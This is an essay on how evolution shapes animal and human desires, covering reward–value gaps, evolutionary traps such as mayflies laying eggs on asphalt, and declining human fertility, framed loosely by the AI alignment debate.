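One account from the alignment debate describes all of these systems as solutions to a "gene/brain alignment problem". Once animals could learn, a bad reward signal became more dangerous, because a clever animal would get better at pursuing the wrong thing. Selection dealt with this by trial and error over about 540 million years. Animals whose brains rewarded swimming towards predators left few descendants, and the animals alive today descend from those with better signals. They have many separate motives, such as feeding, mating, avoiding disease and caring for young, and these often conflict. A gazelle that wants to eat fresh shoots in view of a lion will do so only if its hunger is stronger than its fear.

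A critic has pointed out that selection solves every problem through a huge number of failures, including problems an engineer would find easy. The long record of failure therefore shows how inefficient selection is, but it doesn't support this account's suggestion that matching brains to genes is very hard.

Researchers also disagree about how much the genome specifies. On this account, the genome is more likely to specify many dedicated circuits than a few simple rewards and a powerful general learner. But people with similar learning rules and basic rewards may grow up to want similar things because their childhoods are alike, so a universal motive need not have its own circuit. The evidence for an inborn component is strong for hunger and imprinting, where experimenters can manipulate neurons or control everything an animal sees. It is weaker for human kin detection, where such experiments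 aren't possible.

### From fitness to reward, and from reward to values

An animal's aims can differ from what would raise fitness because of two gaps. The fitness–reward gap is the difference between what would raise fitness and what the brain rewards. The reward–value gap is the difference between what the brain rewards and what the animal comes to care about as an adult.

Unlike the thirst penalty, which helps, some fitness–reward gaps do harm. The reward system of the gosling that follows a zoologist works normally, but the cue has picked out the wrong object. The same happens with unrelated children who grow up together, in a communal nursery or in the household of a future spouse. In studies that Lieberman and colleagues review, such pairs marry less often or have fewer children together, and have more divorces and affairs. Their sexual aversion to each other would have prevented inbreeding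 if they had been siblings. Such errors become more common when surroundings change.

The reward–value gap arises because a reward signal changes the learner without necessarily becoming what the learner wants. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, rewards trained the action network to approach plants, but nothing in that network represented the evaluation itself. Likewise, a child who finds her mother's company rewarding grows up caring about her mother rather than about the activity in her own reward circuits.

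Drugs of abuse suggest that people don't simply value their reward signals. Cocaine exploits a fitness–reward gap by raising dopamine directly, without the food, sex or success that would normally raise it. Most people who have never tried cocaine or heroin don't want to, even if they expect it to feel wonderful. If they simply valued their reward signals, they would have every reason to take these drugs whenever they could do so safely. Many people who are addicted want to stop. Their brains have learned to seek the drug, but they still care more about their health or their children. But addiction also shows that a strong enough reward signal can control someone's behaviour, whether or not it changes their values.

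Electrical stimulation is a more direct test. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Surgeons can implant similar electrodes in people, but neuroscientists, who know this well, don't have it done to themselves. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick made a related argument using an imaginary machine that would give its user any experiences they liked for life. He expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them.

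Some of that refusal may come from a preference for whatever life we already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's case, but the other half chose to leave a pleasant enough life for a reason other than pleasure.

People can also grow up with similar values despite large differences in the rewards that helped form them. People born blind never get whatever reward comes from seeing a smile, but they don't seem to care any less about others. Presumably they can learn to care through touch, voices and shared activity instead.

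The gap between reward and what an animal wants can offset the gap between fitness and reward. A mother who refuses cocaine because she wants to look after her children forgoes the strongest reward signal, and her fitness is probably higher as a result.

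## Why do animals not simply want fitness itself?

The mother who refuses cocaine is thinking about her children, not her fitness. No known animal has the simpler kind of mind that wants only to leave as many descendants as possible and works out for itself when to eat, court or run away. Biologists and economists have offered several reasons for this, some of which explain more than others.

### Adaptation-executers

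In the 1980s the question was part of a dispute over how to study human behaviour. Researchers such as Richard Alexander, William Irons and Paul Turke measured whether people behave in ways that raise their reproductive success. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that a species' varied social systems might all come from one rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that no brain could run on such a rule. He borrowed an analogy from Turke, comparing it to a chess program whose only rule was "win" and which therefore had no way to choose which piece to move.

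Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that an organism blindly executes the programs it inherits, with its present surroundings as the input. Each program spread because it solved some problem for the organism's ancestors. Such an organism is usually called an adaptation-executer, as opposed to a fitness maximiser. Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse the two because they start from the claim that selection favours fitness and wrongly conclude that organisms seek it.

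The two camps would study the same facts differently. For example, unrelated children raised together, as in a kibbutz nursery, develop the sexual aversion to each other described earlier. A researcher looking for adaptive behaviour would ask how this aversion raises fitness on a kibbutz, and might compare the family sizes of people who did and didn't marry a nursery companion. Tooby and Cosmides explain the aversion as an inherited mechanism for avoiding incest, and think this explanation would hold whether the comparison showed that the aversion now raises fitness or lowers it.

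Symons also doubted that counting children reveals much about the mind. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, Napoleon Chagnon had found that men who had killed had more children on average than other men of their age. Turke took this as evidence that striving for a fierce reputation is an adaptation. Symons answered that many psychologies could produce the same correlation, including a general tendency to copy successful people, which Chagnon himself assumed. An adaptation can even correlate with having fewer children. If fever helps to fight infection, for example, the people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people who never caught the infection.

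Researchers who thought human behaviour comes from a general capacity that approximates fitness maximisation didn't claim that people consciously want fitness. Alexander (1990) wrote that people may seek status because it goes with power, which goes with wealth, which goes with access to the resources needed to reproduce, and that they may vehemently deny that reproduction is their goal. Symons reports that some of these researchers even argued that people maximise fitness better when they are unaware of doing it. The dispute was about whether behaviour comes from such a general capacity or from a collection of more specialised programs.

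The chess analogy proves less than Symons thought. A program that could foresee the consequences of every move would need no rule except "win", and an animal with the same foresight about its own actions would need no desire except for descendants. If animals lack that desire, the reason probably involves what they can't foresee or find out.

### Too few lives to learn from

An animal can't find out from its own life which choices raise its fitness. Suppose eating a certain root raises the chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,600 animals that ate the root and 1,600 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. An animal trying to learn from its own survival has only one trial, and it can't learn anything from that trial if it dies.

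Counting offspring is hardly better. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, considers individuals that repeatedly choose between two options whose yields they don't know at first. An individual that judged the options by how many offspring it had while using each would sometimes settle on the worse one by bad luck, because it has so few offspring. An individual that judges them by how much it eats gets far more information and makes fewer mistakes. Its liking for food in effect replaces its own experience with that of many ancestors.

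Selection acts across that many lives. If some animals inherit a liking for the root and always eat it, while the rest never do, the root-eaters leave 10% more offspring. They would grow from 1% to 99% of a simple asexual population in about 96 generations, without any animal learning what the root does.

Robson makes a similar point using Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s. It could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had to score positions by the remaining pieces and their arrangement. Such scores could come from an analysis of many complete games. A liking for food is like the score for a rook, because both replace a calculation too long to carry out.

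Sparse feedback explains well why animals can't use fitness as a reward signal, but not why they couldn't want fitness and treat food as a means to it. Most people want to avoid cancer without having had it, because they rely on what others have found out. An animal somehow born knowing that a root is nourishing could eat it purely for the sake of its descendants.

### Why the information is in desires and not in beliefs

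In what economists call a principal–agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, depends on an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. In Robson's account, nature is the principal and the individual is the agent. Unlike an employer, nature has remarkable control over the agent, including over what it wants. This is a metaphor for the results of selection, but it distinguishes two kinds of information. A long ancestral record shows that food aids survival, but only the individual can see where today's food is.

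*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains why the record of what worked for an animal's ancestors is stored in its desires. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever strength of liking leads to the most surviving young, however complicated the reason. Selection would have to find a vastly larger set of changes by trial and error to build in the knowledge that carrots provide vitamin A, and that vitamin A affects health and so the number of surviving young. Animals therefore act on beliefs that are partly wrong, and their desires can compensate for the errors.

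One of their examples can be read as a choice about food. An animal can eat something or leave it. If it eats, it survives with probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and which the animal judges correctly each time. If it leaves the food, it survives with probability 1/3, but its estimate of this probability is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

An animal that wants only to survive eats whenever p is higher than its impression of the alternative. Say that p is 0.5 and the animal has the impression that its chance without food is 0.7. It goes hungry, and its real chance of survival is 1/3 when it could have been 1/2. Now give it a liking for eating that counts for as much as an extra 1/3 chance of survival. It compares 0.83 with 0.7, and eats. The same liking sometimes does harm. If p is 0.2 and the impression is 0.4, the animal eats although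 it would have been safer to go without. Over all the possible cases, though, the liking helps:

| What the animal wants and knows | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- |
| Wants only to survive, misjudges the risk of going hungry | 50.0% |
| Misjudges the risk in the same way, but also likes eating | 52.5% |
| Wants only to survive, knows the risk of going hungry | 55.6% |

In this example, the best strength for the liking is 1/3, which recovers a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. The most successful of the three animals has no liking for food, but it has to know the odds. Samuelson and Swinkels show more generally that a pure desire for descendants does strictly better than a mixture that includes desires for eating and sex when an agent fully understands how the world works, but that some direct liking or dislike of particular actions almost always helps an agent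 with flawed beliefs.

The strength of a desire therefore need not reflect the importance of its object. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. Also, the only errors that matter are those in close decisions, because a slightly stronger liking changes nothing when one option already seems far better. Samuelson and Swinkels use similar reasoning to explain why cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. A hunter can probably judge well when a trip is too dangerous, but he is less reliable at judging whether he can safely skip the meal in front of him, because famine can follow many years of plenty. It therefore helps if food within reach is especially tempting.

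Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show that under certain assumptions a desire can combine ancestral information with an animal's own observations without loss. Suppose that ancestral experience puts the best amount of some food at 10 units, the animal's own observations put it at 20, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best estimate is the weighted average, (3 × 10 + 20)/4 = 12.5. An animal that wanted only offspring, and knew only what it had observed, would eat 20 units. If it also disliked departing from 10, and this dislike counted for three times as much as its concern for offspring, it would eat 12.5 units without ever having the ancestral information as a belief.

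The strength of the extra desire depends on how an animal's own information compares with the information it inherits from its ancestors. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger in total because there are so many to cross. A strong inborn fear of bears does little harm, since the hiker hardly ever has a good reason to approach one, whatever he believes. But he often has good reasons to cross a river, and his own judgement of the crossing is very useful. If an animal's own information were always incomparably better than the inherited kind, the extra desires would disappear and it would want only offspring.

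### Pleasures that fade

A desire also needs a scale, and brains can't provide an unlimited one. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking options. In this model, happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and a person can't tell two options apart if both offer almost the same expected happiness.

Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100 and that a forager can't detect differences smaller than 2 points. If every 10 pieces of fruit add one point, a route that yields 510 pieces on average feels only one point better than a route that yields 500, so she can't tell which to take. In the model of Rayo and Becker, the best scale gives no happiness below a threshold and full happiness above it. Suppose the threshold is 505 pieces, and harvests follow a bell curve around their average with a standard deviation of 20. The better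 route then passes the threshold 60% of the time and the worse route 40%, so the difference in expected happiness grows from 1 point to 20.

The threshold has to move when her opportunities change. If it stayed at 505 in a rich season, routes that yield 900 and 910 pieces would both pass it every time and would feel identical. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment to the way the pupil of an eye opens in the dark. The best threshold depends on how much the forager can expect to collect, and her past harvests and her neighbours' harvests are both evidence of that. This would explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their peers. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that a related design problem may explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

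These limits explain the form of desires better than their content. In the model, the measured quantity could be offspring, and a moving threshold would improve that measurement too. But the model counts against the common idea that an animal that wanted fitness would get the same additional joy from every further descendant, because even an animal that wanted only descendants would do better if it got used to the ones it had.

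### Desires that depend on beliefs

No animal can observe its own fitness, so a desire for fitness could guide behaviour only through beliefs about it. Others can influence those beliefs. A child who wanted more than a fair share of food could persuade a fitness-seeking mother that feeding this child first would give her the most grandchildren. A man could satisfy the desire falsely by convincing himself that he had dozens of children in other villages. An argument is less likely to remove hunger or fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whom Samuelson and Swinkels quote, says that automatic responses such as freezing have been "test-piloted through the ages".

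Deception can exploit simpler desires too. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has killed her own young, because the chick's open mouth and begging calls trigger her urge to feed. A warbler that wanted descendants, and could reason about where they come from, would let the chick starve. The risk of manipulation therefore favours simple desires only in animals whose reasoning is easier to fool than their senses. That is plausible for humans, whose companions can lie to them, but it is a conjecture.

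### A concept that nobody had

One argument from the alignment debate is that animals don't want fitness itself mainly because their ancestors had no concept of it. Selection can strengthen a desire only if some individuals already have it and act on it. No human ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection had no desire for it to strengthen. Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance only in the 1860s, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness a century later. Chimpanzees can't learn the concept at all, and children want warmth, food and safety years before they could understand it.

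One objection is that our ancestors could have pursued fitness without understanding genetics. They knew what grandchildren were and could count them, and a desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness far better than the desires for comfort, status and novelty that occupy most people. Yet the desire to maximize grandchildren never came to dominate. The critic who raised this objection felt slightly better imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse imagining a hundred.

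Defenders of the argument reply that having the concept is only the first requirement. People also had to make plans based on it and carry them out, the plans had to work, and heritable differences had to affect how inclined people were to make them. They add that many people do want grandchildren to some degree, as one would expect if these requirements were partly met.

This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. The missing concept explains why nobody wanted inclusive fitness as such, but not why the wish for grandchildren is weak. Of the other explanations for that weakness, lack of information is the most convincing. Grandchildren arrive decades after many of the choices that affect their number. A woman of twenty could hardly have worked out whether moving to the next valley, or making peace with her cousin, would leave her with more of them. She could act on her dislike of hunger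 and her wish for respect without working this out.

### When the best policy for a lineage is not the best for its members

Even an animal that knew all the odds could go wrong by wanting the wrong kind of fitness. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of this in 2011, and *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a paper about AI agents, restates it. The model applies equally well to birds. Suppose birds can nest in a valley or on a ridge. Each year has a four-in-five chance of being dry. In dry years, every valley nest succeeds and every ridge nest fails. In wet years, the valley floods and only the ridge nests succeed. Each successful bird leaves three offspring, and all the parents die. Each bird inherits a probability of choosing the valley.

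| Share of the lineage in the valley | Chance that a member succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out in the first wet year |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.74 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.82 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.50 |

The lineage grows fastest when the share of birds in the valley equals the share of dry years, a pattern known as probability matching. A member of that lineage succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than a bird that always nests in the valley. But a lineage that always nests in the valley has an 89% chance of dying out within ten years.

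If fitness means the expected number of offspring, a bird that wanted to maximize its fitness would choose the valley every year rather than match. It could then expect 2.4 offspring, compared with only 2.04 from matching. But the first wet year would wipe out a lineage whose members all had this aim.

A more exact desire, for the largest expected share of the next generation, would avoid this. Price's equation uses offspring relative to the population's average, and when 80% of the birds are in the valley, that average is 2.4 in a dry year and 0.6 in a wet one. A valley bird then leaves 1.25 times the average in four years out of five, and a ridge bird leaves five times the average in one year out of five. The expected value is 1 at both sites, so a bird with this desire would have no reason to prefer either. But it would have to know where the other birds were nesting, which a bird with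 an inherited tendency to vary its choice does not need to know.

This result depends on the birds sharing the same risk. If each nest had its own weather, a lineage would grow fastest with all its members in the valley, and the best policy for the lineage would also be the best for each bird. Brennan and colleagues find that if the risk is shared in only half of the generations, the lineage does best with 88% of its members in the valley.

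### A defect or the better design?

For most animals, separate desires for food, safety, sex and company work better than a single desire for fitness. These animals can't foresee the distant effects of what they do, and their surroundings are usually similar enough to those of their ancestors that inherited likings are good evidence of what promotes fitness. An animal that wanted only fitness would lose that evidence unless it inherited the same information as knowledge, which is much harder to evolve.

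The advantage of ordinary desires over a desire for fitness itself shrinks as an animal understands more, and it can reverse when the animal's surroundings change. People can now look up which foods are nourishing and which diseases are dangerous, and they understand how relatedness works. Their surroundings have also changed, since they now have contraception. Rayo and Robson accept that the ancestral arrangement may no longer be optimal in such conditions. A well-informed person who wanted only descendants would probably leave more of them today than someone with ordinary desires.

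Such a person's lack of a desire for fitness is a defect by the standard of selection, but not by her own. If she realizes that her desires no longer serve her fitness, that gives her no reason to replace them, because she doesn't want fitness.

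## What happens to evolved drives when the environment changes?

A mayfly cannot tell that her behaviour has stopped serving her fitness. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes mayflies that emerge from a mountain creek near Budapest, mate above the road beside it and lay their eggs on the asphalt. A female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on the road.

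Evolutionary mismatch occurs when an evolved trait lowers fitness because the environment differs from the one that selected it. Some mismatches only make an animal do slightly worse than its ancestors did. In an evolutionary trap, the animal prefers an option that is worse for its fitness than another available one. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe the most severe traps as those in which the animal prefers the worst option. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses "evolutionary trap" for any such decision, and "ecological trap" when the decision is about where to live. According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, biologists mostly use "trap" for other species and "mismatch" for humans, though the two ideas overlap.

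A trap starts with a cue, which for mayflies is the horizontally polarised light that reflects off water. This light vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane, and mayflies can see this and use it to find places to lay their eggs. The cue was reliable for most of their history because little else in the landscape reflected light in the same way. Then people built roads, and smooth, dark asphalt polarises light much as water does. Mayflies still respond to the cue as they did before, although it no longer reliably indicates a good place for eggs.

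An evolved preference can also mislead an animal when a familiar place becomes dangerous but still looks attractive. A hayfield may still attract nesting birds after farmers start mowing it before the chicks can fly. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, which builds a model on Price's equation, suggests that this kind of trap is more likely to cause extinction than the addition of a new bad habitat. This is plausible because a new road leaves the creek intact for any mayfly that still uses it.

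### Testing what mayflies respond to

To identify the cue, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, ten on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. In the peak count, 166 landed on the black plastic and none on the other two.

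Shininess alone therefore doesn't attract mayflies. In a later test with another species, 241 landed on the shiny black plastic and only one on matt black cloth, so darkness alone isn't enough either. Of these materials, only the shiny black plastic strongly polarises light horizontally.

These counts show that a mayfly treats a road and water alike, which is enough for her to lose all her eggs if she lands on the road. They don't show that she prefers the road, because they compare the sheets only with one another and not with the creek.

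Two cues can also work together. Females of another mayfly, *Ephoron virgo*, fly upstream before laying, which offsets the downstream drift of their eggs and larvae. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes how lamps on a bridge over the Danube draw these females up from the river. They then lay their eggs on the asphalt because it reflects polarised light from the lamps. About 99% of the dead mayflies on the bridge were female. When the researchers set up lights above the river, polarised light attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarised light of the same intensity.

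### Beetles and beer bottles

The most famous trap involves the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded short brown beer bottles, which Australians call stubbies (retold in Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*).

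They then put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted the bottles in total. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their observation that no beetle left until they removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that he was responding to the colour of the glass and to the way small bumps on it reflect light.

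This was a small test, and it didn't separate colour from reflection or measure how many matings the males lost. In *Why we need ecology and evolution*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues warn against calling a behaviour maladaptive before anyone has measured its effect on fitness. For example, biologists long treated sexual behaviour between animals of the same sex as a mistake, but later found that it can strengthen bonds and reduce conflict with little or no loss of fitness. A beetle can't form a bond with a bottle, so there is strong reason to presume that the behaviour is harmful here, but we don't know how harmful.

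Mensah and colleagues also explain why selection may favour animals that make some mistakes. A broad rule for recognising a mate finds more mates, at the price of more false alarms. Suppose that a male beetle would come across ten females in a season:

| | Strict rule | Broad rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Females recognised | 6 | 9 |
| Loss from two seed pods taken for females, at 0.1 matings each | 0 | 0.2 |
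| Matings before there were bottles | 6 | 8.8 |
| Loss from twelve bottles, at 0.5 matings each | 0 | 6 |
| Matings after the bottles arrive | 6 | 2.8 |

Before bottles appeared, a male with the broad rule was better designed than one that never made a mistake. The bottles reversed that ranking, even though the first male still follows the same rule just as well.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Sometimes an animal responds more strongly to an imitation than to the real thing. Ethologists call such imitations supernormal stimuli, and Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues studied them in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher given a choice of eggs tried to sit on an artificial one far larger than her own.

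Selection can only correct responses to things that animals encounter. If an oystercatcher's natural eggs vary slightly in size and the larger ones tend to produce healthier chicks, a tendency to favour the largest egg will help her reproduce. The same tendency would lead her to favour an egg as big as her body, but her ancestors never encountered one, so a more complicated rule with an upper limit on size would have given them no advantage.

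Researchers have also applied the idea to evolutionary traps. A figure caption from Robertson, Rehage and Sih's 2013 review, reproduced in ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, describes the beer bottle's colour and reflection as supernormal, and Szaz and colleagues use the same word for asphalt. The evidence is weaker than Tinbergen's because his animals chose between the natural object and the exaggerated one, whereas Gwynne and Rentz put out bottles without a female beside them. The males' refusal to leave suggests that the bottles were supernormal, but they might have stayed just as long with a real female.

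### Cuckoos and their hosts

A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick also responds to an exaggerated stimulus. In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that warblers bring a single cuckoo about as much food as a whole brood of their own. The warblers brought less to a lone blackbird chick of the same size, so the cuckoo's size doesn't explain this. When a loudspeaker beside the blackbird played the cuckoo's rapid begging call, which sounds like many chicks, the warblers brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo.

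Cuckoos and their hosts have been in an arms race for a very long time, without humans introducing anything new. Hosts that threw out odd-looking eggs left more offspring, which favoured cuckoos whose eggs looked like the host's, which in turn favoured hosts that were better at telling the eggs apart. Because cuckoos were part of the environment that selected today's warblers, the case doesn't fit the definition of mismatch, and neither does the fluke that steers an ant. Cuckoos also keep evolving in response to their hosts, unlike the asphalt that attracts mayflies. A warbler population that stopped responding to one kind of call would favour cuckoos with another.

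A warbler may reject a cuckoo's egg but still raise a cuckoo chick several times her own size. Rejecting chicks can do more harm than the cuckoo does, because a female may abandon her own brood by mistake. Suppose that 5 nests in 100 contain a cuckoo and each of the other 95 contains three young warblers. A female that abandons a cuckoo has time to raise one extra chick later, so a perfect defence would add five chicks per 100 nests. If females also abandon one in twenty of their own broods, they lose three chicks each time and raise one later, a net loss of 9.5 chicks per 100 nests. This loss is larger than the gain of five, so females that never abandon chicks leave more offspring on average, even though they waste a summer whenever they raise a cuckoo.

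### Snakes that stopped eating toads

Once a trap exists, selection favours animals that respond less to the cue. A well-known example began in 1935, when people brought the cane toad to Australia, which had no native toads of that family. Few Australian snakes could survive the toad's poison, and red-bellied black snakes, which feed mainly on frogs, reportedly declined steeply where toads arrived.

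Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, collected twelve of these snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and twelve from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its largest poison glands removed. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from places with toads did. In a separate test with 41 snakes, toad poison slowed the swimming of snakes from places with toads less than it slowed the others. Snakes were also more resistant the longer toads had been in their area.

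The snakes could have acquired these differences during their own lives, so Phillips and Shine tried to produce them in snakes that had never met a toad. They fed sixteen snakes a mouse or lizard laced with a large but survivable dose of the poison. Afterwards the snakes ate the same kind of prey as readily as before. Four smaller doses over several weeks didn't make snakes more resistant either. The most likely explanation is that both traits evolved, in fewer than 23 snake generations.

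The groups were small. The avoidance could be an inborn dislike of toads or an evolved ability to learn from one bad meal. The toads also became smaller and less poisonous the longer they had been in an area, so the snakes' evolution accounts for only part of the improvement.

Selection made the black snakes' feeding drive a better proxy for fitness by narrowing what they treat as food. They still eat because they are hungry and something smells like food. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they came any closer to wanting descendants.

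### A race between evolution and extinction

Adaptation that saves a declining population is called evolutionary rescue. It depends heavily on how many animals already avoid the trap when the trap appears. Suppose a population of 10,000 reproduces asexually, animals caught by the trap leave 0.5 offspring each, and animals with an allele for avoiding it leave 1.2.

| Generation | Population if 500 avoid the trap at first | Population if 5 avoid it at first |
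| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,541 | 325 |
| 10 | 3,105 | 41 |
| 15 | 7,704 | 77 |

In theory, both populations recover, but the second first falls to about 41 animals, and one bad winter could kill them all. More generally, Schlaepfer and colleagues note that a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall below a critical size before the population adapts. The black snakes had an advantage because half of those from toad-free places already refused to eat the toad.

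Other predators of the cane toad have done worse. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) reports counts of two species of monitor lizard at 45 sites across the toad's range. One species collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, including some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The second species was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other food.

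Learning would be faster than evolution, but a mayfly dies soon after laying her eggs, without seeing whether they hatch, and a snake that swallows a large toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid them.

### Butterflies that adapted too well

Selection can also lead a population into a trap. In *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, Singer and Parmesan (2018) followed an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly in western North America. Its caterpillars originally fed on *Collinsia*, a small, short-lived native plant. Cattle ranching then introduced a European plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, which was new to the species and stayed green for much longer. Butterflies that laid their eggs on the plantain had more surviving offspring.

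By 2005 every butterfly in the meadow laid its eggs only on plantain, according to Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm*. Ranching ended that year, after the owner's death. The butterflies could no longer use the plantain, and UT Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* reports that the population soon died out. Singer and Parmesan's team had warned of this in 1993, noting that human habits can change faster than insects can evolve. In 2013 and 2014 butterflies that fed on *Collinsia* recolonised the meadow.

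Before 2005, preferring plantain raised each generation's fitness, and an observer in 2004 would have called the butterfly population well adapted. The population died out after the cattle left because selection had removed the preference for *Collinsia* while it was useless. Selection can't preserve an allele because it will be useful later. If a few butterflies had kept laying eggs on *Collinsia*, even though this lowered their own fitness, the population might have survived.

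### How common are traps?

To show that a trap exists, researchers must measure both what animals prefer and how well they survive or reproduce after choosing it. Few studies do both. Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, found 518 studies of how sea animals respond to rapid change caused by people. Only 18 combined an experiment on preference with a direct measure of fitness. Of these, six found evidence of a trap, seven found that animals chose the better habitat, and five found no clear difference in fitness between habitats.

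A third is a high share, but it can't be generalized to all animals, because researchers tend to look for traps where they already suspect them. Other studies often find no trap. *Northern Bobwhite roost site selection influences survival during the non-breeding season* tested whether these American quail roost in places that harm them. The birds with the strongest preference for woody cover had about a 60% chance of surviving the season, compared with averages of 31% and 40% in the two years of the study.

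A 2026 meta-analysis offers broader evidence on how animals change the timing of events such as breeding as the climate warms. In Leibniz-IZW's *Clear effects, complex implications*, lead author Viktoriia Radchuk says most of the studies found that these shifts were adaptive. A bird may lay earlier, for example, as the best time for laying moves forward. University College Cork's *Meta study reveals mechanisms of animals adaptations to cope with climate change* adds that a notable number of cases showed the opposite. Timing is only one kind of response, and temperature often remains an informative cue as the climate warms, so animals may respond less well to things like roads and bottles. Still, the result counts against the idea that a changed environment usually makes an animal's evolved responses harmful.

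*Susceptibility of bats to ecological and evolutionary traps* (Tanalgo, Dela Cruz and Russo, 2025) identifies 318 bat species at risk from potential traps that people create, but describes the mechanisms as poorly understood. It is even harder to judge how often populations escape. The model based on Price's equation suggests that rapid evolution could save many of them. *How ecology can trap evolution under climate change* (Thakur and Peichel, 2026) describes ways in which this could fail. Flexible behaviour may shield animals from selection while hidden problems build up, and an unreliable cue may cause evolution to favour the wrong trait.

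The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely write up ordinary successes, such as a mayfly laying her eggs in a creek. Gwynne and Rentz won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. They would not have won it for reporting that beetles mate with females. Ecology has a broader problem with publication bias. *Publication bias impacts on effect size*, which drew on 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology, found that studies overestimated effects about fourfold.

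There is also a bias in the other direction, because a trap that wipes out a population within a few years may leave nothing for a biologist to study unless someone was already monitoring the site.

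## Does low human fertility show that people are misaligned with their genes?

Total fertility is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates held throughout her childbearing years. Worldwide, it fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the newest full set of UN estimates, gives 2.25 for 2024. Pew Research Center lists the UN's regional figures for 2025: 4.0 in Africa, 2.1 in Oceania, 1.9 in Asia, 1.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1.6 in Northern America and 1.4 in Europe.

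A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman, or slightly more where many people die young. N-IUSSP's *Total fertility by gross national income (GNI) per capita* reports that fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which hold 68% of the world's people. Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate world fertility at about 2.2 or lower in 2026, possibly below replacement for the first time in history.

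Yet the world has about 8.3 billion people, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports that the UN projects 0.83% growth for the year. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect 9 billion in 2056.

A population can grow while its fertility is below replacement because past growth has left it with many young people. Suppose a country has 100 old people, 150 parents and 200 children, and from now on every couple has 1.8 children, all of whom survive:

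| | Old people | Parents | Children | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | 150 | 200 | 450 |
| One generation later | 150 | 200 | 180 | 530 |
| Two generations later | 200 | 180 | 162 | 542 |
| Three generations later | 180 | 162 | 146 | 488 |

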